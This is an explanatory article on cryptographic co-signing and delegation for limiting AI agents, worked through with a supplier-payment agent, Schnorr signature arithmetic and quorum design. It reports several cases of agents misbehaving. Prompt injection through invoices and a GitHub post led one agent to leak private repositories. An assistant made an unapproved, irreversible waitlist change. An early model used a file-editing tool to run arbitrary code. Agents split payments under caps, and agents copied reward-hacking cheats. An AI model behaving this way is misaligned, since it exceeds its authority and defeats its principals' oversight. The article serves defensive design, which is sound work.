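# Cryptographic co-signing and delegation for limiting what AI agents can do

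## Keys, signatures and the parties to a joint approval

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, accounts or wallets on someone's behalf. To send email, edit files, publish code or move money, it needs a credential, such as a password, access token or cryptographic key, that a service accepts as proof of authority. Agents often inherit their owners' existing credentials. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, calls these bearer secrets, because anyone who holds one can use it, from any machine, for anything it permits. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens.

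With cryptographic co-signing, the service carries out the most important actions only after the agent and one or more other parties have each signed the same request. For other actions, the owner delegates authority by signing a mandate that states what the agent may do alone, the limits on it, and when the mandate expires.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The verifier is the service, contract or gateway that checks the signatures and then carries out or refuses the action. A co-signer is any party, other than the agent, whose signature an action needs. A checker is a co-signer that is a program, whether it runs fixed rules or another AI model. The quorum is the rule that defines which sets of signers are enough, for example two of three, or one person and one checker.

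### The running example

A manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches them with purchase orders and pays them. It can also edit a supplier's bank details, because suppliers sometimes change banks. An edit moves no money, but it determines where every later payment to that supplier goes, so one wrong edit can cost far more than one wrong payment.

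The three possible co-signers are a checker, which compares each request with the order book and the supplier's history, and two members of the finance staff. The verifier is a payment service that runs on machines the agent cannot administer. It alone holds the credentials for the company's bank account and supplier register. Suppose for now that the service changes bank details only when the agent, the checker and one of the two finance staff have all signed the change.

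### How a signature works

Each signer has a private key, kept secret, for making signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, credit the idea to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 work. A digital signature depends on the message as well as the key, so a signature copied from one document to a different one will fail the check.

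Signing software also relies on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. If one digit of an account number changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The action hash is the fingerprint of the exact action, including the payee, account, amount, currency and anything else that determines its effect. Since "4800" and "4,800.00" give different hashes, the signers and the verifier must agree on one way to write an action before they hash it.

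The Schnorr signature, named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, is simple enough to compute by hand. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a scheme for several signers and describes the single-signer version in an appendix. The letters used below come from that appendix.

All the multiplication happens modulo 103, which means dividing by 103 and keeping the remainder. Everyone agrees on a starting number, $g = 64$. Its successive powers are

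64, 79, 9, 61, 93, 81, 34, 13, 8, 100, 14, 72, 76, 23, 30, 66, 1

and then the list begins again. There are 17 of them, so the group has order 17 and exponents count modulo 17. The private key is an exponent, here $sk = 7$. The public key is the corresponding power, $PK = 64^7 = 34$. To sign a message, the signer's software takes these steps:

1. It picks a fresh random exponent $r$, the nonce. Here $r = 8$, and $R = 64^8 = 13$.
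2. It hashes $R$, the public key and the message together to get a number $c$, the challenge. Suppose $c = 4$.
3. It computes $z = r + c \cdot sk = 8 + 4 \cdot 7 = 36$, which is 2 modulo 17.
4. It sends out the signature $(R, z) = (13, 2)$.

The verifier has the message, the signature and the public key. It recomputes $c$ and checks that

$$g^z = R \cdot PK^c.$$

Modulo 103, the left side is $64^2 = 79$, and the right side is $13 \cdot 34^4 = 13 \cdot 14 = 182 = 79$. The two sides agree for any honest signature because $g^{r + c \cdot sk}$ equals $g^r \cdot (g^{sk})^c$. The signer used the private key to compute $z$, but the random nonce masks the key, and the verifier never needs to see the key or the nonce.

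If someone alters the account number on the way to the payment service, the hash changes, say to $c = 5$. The right-hand side becomes $13 \cdot 34^5 = 13 \cdot 64$, which is 8 instead of 79, so the service refuses.

Computing $c$ as a hash that includes $R$ prevents the following forgery. Suppose a forger knew beforehand that the challenge would be 4. The forger could pick any $z$, say 5, and solve the check for $R$. Modulo 103, $64^5 = 93$, and $R = 14$ fits because $14 \cdot 34^4 = 14 \cdot 14 = 196 = 93$. The pair (14, 5) would pass, even though the forger never had the key. When $c$ depends on $R$, every new choice of $R$ produces a new and unpredictable challenge, so the forger can no longer choose $R$ to fit a challenge known in advance.

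The signer must use a fresh nonce for each signature. If the signer reuses $r = 8$ on a second message whose challenge is 5, then $z = 8 + 5 \cdot 7 = 43$, which is 9 modulo 17. Anyone who sees both signatures can subtract the first $z$ from the second to get $9 - 2 = (5 - 4) \cdot sk$, so the private key is 7. Connolly and colleagues insist on uniformly random nonces for this reason.

The scheme gives no protection with numbers this small. Anyone can look through the list of powers and see that 34 is the seventh, and a forger who guesses the challenge is right one time in 17. Real groups are much larger. The one Bitcoin uses has an order close to $2^{256}$, a 78-digit number, and its elements are points on a curve instead of remainders, but the equations stay the same. Finding the exponent from the power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no known method solves it at that size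 on an ordinary computer. A sufficiently large quantum computer could, and Connolly and colleagues state that Schnorr signatures offer no security against one.

### What unforgeability promises

The standard definition of unforgeability for signatures comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who complained that people called schemes "secure" without naming the attack. In their definition, the attacker may ask the real signer to sign messages of the attacker's choice, one at a time, and may use each answer to choose the next message. The scheme is unforgeable if the attacker still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any message the signer hasn't signed, even a nonsensical one. They give the example of a notary public, who should be able to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand without putting the seal at risk of forgery.

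Under the same definition, getting the real signer to sign something is not forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to passing round an authentic handwritten signature. An agent that signs requests because of emails it has read is in much the same position as the notary. If a fake supplier writes to the purchasing agent and persuades it to sign a change of bank details, the signature is genuine, the scheme is unbroken, and the next payment goes to the thief. Better cryptography for the agent's key would not prevent this, but a second signer who looked at the request might. Connolly and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint signature validate the message before signing, so that none becomes a "signing oracle" for whatever arrives.

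A valid signature also does not establish that a person understood the action or wanted it. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, Schneier (2000) wrote of the email program that had computed his signatures on thousands of documents, "I am not signing anything; my computer is." Someone could write a version of that program that displays one message and signs another. According to Schneier, the mathematics proves that the private key was present in some computer when it calculated the signature. Whether the signature reflects a person's intention depends on the devices involved, what they display and how closely the person pays attention.

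### From one signer to several

Cryptographers began working on joint and delegated signing soon after digital signatures appeared, decades before AI agents, and they expected the signers to be people and institutions. Multisignatures, in which each signer has a separate key, date from the 1980s. Threshold cryptography, in which several parties hold pieces of one key, followed late in that decade, and Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel presented threshold cryptosystems in 1989. For years, its main users were certificate authorities, armed forces and governments with very valuable secrets to protect. Proxy signatures, which let a delegate sign with a principal's permission, arrived in 1996.

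### What can go wrong

Prompt injection may mislead the purchasing agent: an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. Ganesan summarises a 2025 case in which a malicious post in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent needed no further authorisation because one token covered every repository the user could access.

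An agent can also do harm without an attacker, either by making a mistake or by pursuing something other than what its principal wanted. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. ASD linked the case to the risks of misaligned goals and unintended behaviour in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), its guidance for organisations. A duped agent, a mistaken one and a wilful one look the same to the payment service, because each submits a well-formed request with a valid signature. Co-signing has the advantage that the rule works without anyone having to diagnose the agent's reasons.

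A thief may steal a key without involving the agent. In the 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool for programmers, malicious package versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, using AI tools already installed on those machines to help with the search. If the purchasing agent's key is stolen, the thief still needs signatures from the checker and a member of the finance staff. It is worse if a staff member's key is stolen, because it may be easy to trick the agent into signing.

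Joint approval can also fail on the approver's side. A compromised screen can show the finance officer the supplier's usual account number while the device signs a different one, which is the same attack as Schneier's rogue program. Blind signing, which means signing data that one cannot read or interpret, has the same result without any tampering. Even when the screen is accurate, the approver may approve by habit without examining the request (automatic approval).

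Protocol designers tend to leave this last group out. Ganesan's threat model excludes a person who knowingly approves a harmful action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) excludes the same person and also assumes that nobody has compromised the approver's phone. These exclusions are reasonable, because a proof has to limit what it covers. For the manufacturer, they mean that a security proof of the protocol covers the misled agent and the stolen agent key much better than it covers the two people in finance.

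### Enforcing the rule outside the agent

Suppose the company instructs the agent to ask finance before changing a supplier's bank details, but the payment service accepts any request that carries the agent's token. Whoever controls the agent can then skip this step without the service detecting it. Moving the rule from the instructions into the program that runs the agent gives only limited protection. Ganesan lists controls that run in the agent's own process among four recurring causes of failure, because content that subverts the agent can subvert them too, and cites coding agents whose trust prompts an attacker could bypass with a settings file in the repository. Capable models have also bypassed such barriers without an attacker's help. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) recount in *I-HITL* that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a tool meant for editing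 files to run arbitrary code.

So the payment service has to apply the rule itself. It keeps the signers' public keys and the quorum where the agent cannot edit them. When a request comes in, the service computes the action hash from the action it is about to perform, checks each signature against that hash, and confirms that the signatures come from enough different signers and that nobody has used the approval before. If every check passes, it performs that action and no other. If any check fails, it refuses, so a lying agent cannot make the service break the rule.

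Requiring joint signatures limits the agent only if the service that checks them is the only route to the money. If the agent can find an old bank password in a shared folder, or reach an administrator's account through a browser, it can move money without the signatures. The list of approved keys needs as much protection as the account, because an agent that can enrol a new "finance officer" can approve its own requests.

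### A signed approval and a click

Many products already pause an agent until a person approves, usually by clicking a button in a chat tool or typing "yes". Kumaresan (2026) objects that the service which requested such an approval can often fabricate it, and that outsiders can rarely verify it afterwards. The approval is recorded in a database, where anyone with write access can create the same entry. Kumaresan's protocol, *counter-sign*, is a company's draft with no standing as a standard. Under it, the agent signs a request, which never counts as authority, and the approver answers with a signature from a key that the coordinating service does not hold. In one worked example, which is close to the manufacturer's case, an agent proposes to release a payout to a vendor, and the request is rejected if the financial controller does not sign within 600 seconds.

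Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval, whether a click or a signature, protects an action only if it meets two conditions. Someone who has taken over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that the service then executes. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition. They recount a red-team exercise in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then double-checked, and got both answers from the same person, who was not its owner. A one-time code fails the second condition because it fits any request. They also audited ten of the software frameworks that run agents and found none that produced an approval record a third party could verify.

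The signature has to cover the action hash. If the finance officer's phone instead signs a statement approving the agent's whole session, the signature is still valid, but the agent can attach any account number afterwards.

A click can work quite well as approval. In experiments with simulated approvers and language models in place of people, Kodathala and colleagues found that approval on a separate device had no measurable benefit over a plain confirmation on the agent's own machine, as long as trusted code generated the confirmation from the actual request. A separate device does help when an attacker controls the agent's machine and can answer the confirmation there. Signatures over the action hash also help if a supplier complains months later that its money went elsewhere. The manufacturer can use them to show an auditor which keys approved which account number, so the auditor doesn't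 have to trust the payment service's logs.

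## Deciding which actions need a second signature

To spare its finance staff from approving most of what the agent does, the manufacturer has to sort the agent's actions into three classes: those the agent may take alone, those that need a co-signer, and those it may never take, whoever signs. The simplest rule, a second signature for everything, would require staff to approve about 400 payments a week, plus every email and file edit. Many products already come close to this rule, using clicks instead of signatures. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 15 systems that pause an agent for approval and found that most prompt the user about one command or call at a time.

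### A sorting procedure

1. List every action that the agent's credentials permit, including those its job doesn't require.
2. Ban harmful actions that the job never requires, such as deleting payment records.
3. Pick out the actions that change the controls, meaning the signers, the limits, the payee list and the code that enforces the rules. Ban the agent from these too, unless its job includes proposing one of them. In that case, apply the strictest quorum the company has.
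4. For each remaining action, ask whether the company could undo it without anyone else's help.
5. Estimate the most the action could cost, first if the agent takes it once and then if the agent repeats it all week.
6. Let the agent act alone where the company can undo the action or can afford the worst weekly total. Require a co-signer for everything else, including any action missing from the list.

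The list starts from the agent's credentials because whoever controls the agent can use all of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms state which classes of action each agent may and may not take. Under this proposal, the statement is false if the agent's access rights extend beyond the permitted actions. The safest way to ban an action is therefore to leave out the function that performs it, so the payment service should give the agent no way to delete records.

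When a request arrives, the service should check the bans first, then the actions the agent may take alone, and send whatever remains to a co-signer. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend this order, which stops a broad permission from overriding a ban. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Class | Reason |
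|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with an order | Alone | It changes nothing outside the company |
| Pay an approved supplier up to €500, within weekly caps | Alone | The company can afford the worst total |
| Pay more than €500, or go over a cap | Co-signer | The loss could be large |
| Email a document to an outsider | Co-signer | Nobody can make the recipient forget it |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Co-signer, strictest quorum | It redirects every later payment |
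| Add a signer, raise a limit or alter the payment service | Never | It changes the controls |

### Whether the company can undo the action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". But an undo button is weak evidence that an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo: the full earlier state was recorded, the principal can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A bank transfer fails the second condition because the recipient has to send the money back, and an email fails the third. A change of bank details meets all three until the next payment goes out.

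Restoring the old state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi rolled a file back to a saved copy, they erased a colleague's later edits in every test that included such edits.

Some actions fall between "reversible" and "irreversible" because the company can make up for them at a known, limited cost. The agent should ask before taking these, or draw on a budget approved in advance. An overpayment to a supplier of ten years fits this class because the company can deduct it from the next invoice, but the same overpayment to a stranger does not. An action's class therefore depends on the details of the request as well as the name of the tool.

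People disagree about these labels. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the tool developers' descriptions, and 118 differed. For 61 of those tools, the difference determined whether the agent would have to ask for approval. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI help, 75 ratings matched, and Sufi's ratings were stricter for 67 of the other 73. Waghmare and Sufi put any call the classifier doesn't recognise in the strictest class, which is sensible because people often disagree even about the calls it does recognise.

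Amazon's cloud security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, offers a coarser starting point. Reads run without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter. AWS insists that fixed rules make the final classification. If a language model made it after reading the same invoice as the agent, instructions hidden in the invoice could mislead both, and the model could mark the request as low-risk.

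Under the AWS baseline, a person would review even a €40 payment. AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations if the reviewer ties each approval to a specific command, parameter or resource and can revoke it. For riskier operations, it advises either prohibiting standing approvals or reconfirming them regularly. The manufacturer's €500 allowance is a standing approval for payments, so it is defensible only if the company also limits the total.

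### Actions that change the controls

Wrongly approving a payment costs the amount of that payment, but wrongly approving a higher limit, a new signer or a new version of the payment service can cost everything in the account, because later payments no longer need approval.

Suppose a thief who controls the agent wants to make ten large payments, each of which needs a co-signer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers using an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. If the co-signer did no better and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten payments being approved would be $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%. If the thief instead asked for one change that raised the agent's limit above the size of those payments, the chance of approval would be 55%, and no co-signer would then review the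 payments.

Changes to the controls need at least as strict a quorum as any action they could allow. If one finance officer can edit the list of signers alone, that officer can bypass every rule that requires two people. The company can safely exempt most changes that only reduce the agent's authority. For example, one person should be able to lower its limit immediately.

These changes are easy to miss because they often look like ordinary work. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but the transaction replaced the code that controlled the wallet. The coding agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because doing so could change the agent's own permission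 settings. For the manufacturer, the list of suppliers' bank accounts counts as a control, even though the agent edits it as part of its job. The €500 allowance applies only to approved suppliers, so anyone who can change an approved supplier's account details can redirect that money.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If the agent makes 400 payments a week and may pay up to €500 each time, it can send out €200,000 each week without a co-signer. It can also get around the limit on a single invoice by paying a €4,800 bill in ten instalments of €480. An agent that is trying to finish its task may start splitting bills by itself, even if no thief is involved.

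*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with a purchasing agent that has a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases of $90 are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. Checking each purchase separately cannot catch this, however accurate the check is. The remedy is to check the running total, which the payment service has to keep because the agent could misreport it.

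Suppose the manufacturer's genuine small invoices come to about €48,000 a week. It could let the agent pay up to €60,000 a week on its own, with no more than €1,500 of that going to any one payee. Any payment that would take the week's total over either limit would go to a co-signer.

| Rules in force | Most the agent can pay alone in a week | Most that one payee can receive |
|---|---|---|
| €500 per payment | €200,000 | €200,000 |
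| The same, plus €60,000 per week | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| The same, plus €1,500 per payee per week | €60,000 | €1,500 |

The split invoice now stops after three instalments, since a fourth would bring the total to €1,920. More generally, if a thief controls $k$ approved payees, the most that can reach them in a week is

$$\min(200{,}000,\ 60{,}000,\ 1{,}500k)$$

euros. With three payees, that is €4,500, and the thief would need 40 to use up the weekly cap. This is another reason to guard the payee list.

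The service should total payments over any seven consecutive days. If the total resets every Monday, the agent can pay out €60,000 late on Sunday and another €60,000 a few hours later. Where it can, the service should also combine payments to accounts with the same owner. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts defeat a running total, and a supplier registered under ten names would otherwise get ten caps. Even a sound weekly cap only slows a theft that nobody notices. A payee who receives €1,500 a week gets €78,000 in a year.

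European payment law already combines the two kinds of limit. Article 16 of the EU's rules on payment authentication, published on EUR-Lex, lets a provider skip the stronger identity check for an online payment of up to €30. The payer's earlier payments since the last such check must also total no more than €100, or number no more than five. The €100 test covers earlier payments only, so a payer who has reached €100 can still make one more payment of €30 without the check. A company that writes its own cap should count the payment under review toward the total. The EU is replacing its payment legislation, and the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, as Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks*.

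Sometimes a cap on the number of changes protects better than a cap on money. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a replacement recipient for each but expects to use at most one. A cap on the money going to replacements must be at least 12 units, in case the largest payout changes. If it does change, a compromised agent can pay 12 units to the old recipient and 4 units to each of the three unneeded replacements, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the rule allows only one replacement, at most 16 units can go to the wrong recipients. They prove that no rule can do better if it allows every approved plan and has no information yet about which plan is current. The manufacturer could likewise limit how many suppliers' bank details may change in a week.

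Harm can also accumulate across steps that involve no money. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so a rule that covers only the final step would allow it.

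An action's class can depend on what the agent has already done. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that moves any outgoing message to the strictest class once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of earlier agent runs, this rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval for every write. It needed only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. It would have stopped the 11 additional attacks only because it treated retrieving a web page as a way to leak data.

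### When users write the rules themselves

Many products leave users to decide which actions need approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

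One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
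|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model decides what to ask | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. The gap between them and the AI-screened group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the time saving was not reliable either. Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

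Most participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. Private data is the clearest case, since no task required it and "never" would not have blocked any task. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", and the 23 who chose "ask" approved 32 of the 46 requests. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between the other two options.

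The experiment lasted minutes, and nobody's own money was at risk. A company can also write narrower rules than four broad categories allow. Even so, "ask" is a poor default for an action the company already knows it never wants.

### Asking seldom or asking often

The case for asking often starts with the price of a missed theft. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is bad, $r$ the share of bad requests the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from one, and $c$ the cost of a review. Leaving aside the cost of wrongly refusing a good request, asking pays when

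$$p \cdot r \cdot L > c.$$

With the best of the four displays that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision and caught 76% of unsafe requests. At €40 an hour, each review costs about €0.37. Reviewing a €500 payment is therefore worth the cost if more than about one in 1,000 such payments is unsafe. For a change of bank details that could misdirect €50,000, the threshold is one in 100,000. Yan's results also support frequent review, since the group that saw every action blocked the most overreach and spent only slightly longer.

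The case for asking rarely is that $r$ does not stay fixed. AWS warns that routing every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and a later section reviews the evidence. An 18-action session cannot show how well someone would review 400 payments a week, which would take 3.7 hours at 33 seconds each. Reviewers also refuse good requests. With the same display, Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 17 of 120. At that rate, the manufacturer would delay 57 genuine payments a week. Finance staff would probably refuse fewer, because half the requests in the experiment were malicious, but some suppliers would still be paid late.

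Letting an agent take a dangerous action alone is worse than requiring a second signature for a harmless one. If the company puts a dangerous action in the "alone" class, nobody sees it until the money has gone. If it puts a harmless one in the "co-signer" class, it loses some time and some of the reviewer's attention. Software that sorts actions has the same trade-off. Yan simulated "never" rules with a language model that sorted tools by their descriptions. The model missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should not have. Sending the uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

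For the manufacturer, this favours requiring approval for every change of bank details but for very few small payments. The company can revise these requirements as approvals accumulate. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals for the same recipient into a narrow rule for that recipient. If finance has approved the same €900 monthly invoice twelve times, the company could let the agent pay that supplier up to €900 once a month. The new rule raises a limit, so adopting it requires the strictest quorum.

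## Choosing the co-signers and how many must agree

For each action that needs a co-signer, the manufacturer has to decide whose signatures count and which combinations are enough. The simplest quorum is a flat "k of n" threshold, which any k of the n enrolled keys can meet. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide to shared cryptocurrency accounts, gives one key to the agent and two to people, and requires signatures from any two of the three keys. Every pair includes a person only because people hold two of the keys. If the owner later gives one of those two keys to a checker, the agent and the checker can move money by themselves.

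### Which sets of signers can act

Let A be the purchasing agent, C the checker, and P and Q the two finance officers. For each rule, the table lists the smallest sets of signers that can act and the smallest sets that can block every action by refusing.

| Rule | Sets that can act | Sets that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of A, P, Q | AP, AQ, PQ | Any two |
| Any 2 of A, C, P | AC, AP, CP | Any two |
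| Any 2 of all four | AC, AP, AQ, CP, CQ, PQ | Any three |
| Any 3 of all four | ACP, ACQ, APQ, CPQ | Any two |
| A, C and one person | ACP, ACQ | A alone, C alone, or P and Q together |
| A, C and both people | ACPQ | Anyone alone |

The three-of-four rule always involves a person, but it lets A, P and Q act without the checker. So far the manufacturer has used the fifth rule, which requires signatures from specific roles rather than a set number of keys. Under that rule, however, a broken checker stops all approvals until someone repairs it.

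A thief who controls the agent can sign as A. The rule "any 2 of A, P, Q" then requires approval from only one person, and the thief can ask both P and Q. With the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers approved 24% of unsafe requests. If P and Q each approved at that rate, independently, and the thief could ask Q after P refused, the thief would have a $1 - 0.76^2$, or 42%, chance of success. A refusal from either person should therefore close the request.

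*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule that counts refusals as well as approvals. A request fails if a co-signer with a veto refuses it, or if refusals reach a set number. Otherwise it passes if enough co-signers approve, and goes to further review if they don't. A veto is risky because anyone who can trick its holder into refusing can block genuine payments.

Some systems give keys different weights instead of roles. This works with one checker if A and C get two votes each, P and Q get one each, and an action needs five votes. But if the company adds a second checker, D, and wants approval from any one person and any one checker, no weights can express the rule. P and C together must reach the threshold $t$, and so must Q and D, so the four weights add up to at least $2t$. But P and Q together must fall short of $t$, and so must C and D, so the same weights add up to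 less than $2t$. The payment service therefore needs a list of roles.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), an individual's draft with no standing as a standard, specifies a list that pairs each role with a named approver. A signature from anyone else does not count, even if it is valid. The approvers must be different people, and none may have made the request. They must also use different keys, because otherwise one phone enrolled under two names would count twice.

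Separate keys help little if one party controls both. Accountants use the term "separation of duties" for the rule that the person who requests a payment may not approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a warning that agents can defeat this rule by routing requests through each other. The purchasing agent must therefore have no way to instruct the checker, and preferably different staff should administer the two.

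### How much an extra signature protects

Suppose that three checkers each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, all three approve $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of harmful requests. At least two of them approve

$$3 \cdot 0.1^2 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests fool all three checkers, perhaps because the forged invoices are very good, while each checker's overall error rate stays at 10%. On the other 95% of harmful requests, each checker errs at some rate $q$, where $0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$. That makes $q$ about 5.3%. If these remaining errors are independent, all three checkers approve

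$$0.05 + 0.95q^3 \approx 5.0\%$$

of harmful requests, and at least two approve

$$0.05 + 0.95\,(3q^2(1-q) + q^3) \approx 5.8\%.$$

Requiring more signatures also blocks more legitimate requests. If each of three checkers wrongly refuses 5% of these requests, independently of the others, $0.95^3$, or 85.7%, will get all three signatures, and 99.3% will get at least two.

| | All 3 must sign | Any 2 of 3 must sign |
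|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved, independent errors | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests approved, 5% fool all three | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Good requests approved | 85.7% | 99.3% |

If the checkers' errors are independent, requiring the third signature makes harmful approvals 28 times rarer, but the company turns away one good request in seven instead of one in 140. If the checkers share the weakness, the company turns away just as many good requests, but harmful approvals fall only from 5.8% to 5.0%. Requiring more checkers with the same weakness cannot bring that rate below 5%.

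### How often AI models make the same mistakes

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent. When both error rates are 10%, the formula reduces to $1\% + 9\% \cdot \rho$. In the example above, about 5.3% of harmful requests fool both checkers in any given pair, so $\rho$ is about 0.47.

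Measured correlations are not far from that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \cdot 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

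At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent. The manufacturer shouldn't expect exactly these figures, because many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, whereas an account number either matches or doesn't.

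Models also tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three developers' models and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

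Using checkers from different developers may do very little to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models, so better checkers are not necessarily more independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one reading method, choosing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

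Testing checkers in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose each of three checkers errs on 10% of harmful requests, and each pair errs together on 5%. All three err together on 5% of harmful requests if every pair errs on the same ones, but on none if each pair errs on different ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise error rates don't determine how often all the models fail together. The paper reports that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

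So the manufacturer should run its whole panel on the same set of known-bad requests and count how many get through. It can also find some shared errors without known answers, using a method from Gorbett and colleagues. The manufacturer asks each checker separately whether an account belongs to the supplier and whether it doesn't. If two checkers say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The method misses checkers that answer both questions wrongly, because each checker's two answers are consistent.

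### When agents copy one another

Models can also come to share errors by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

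Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record gave the cheat no label, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

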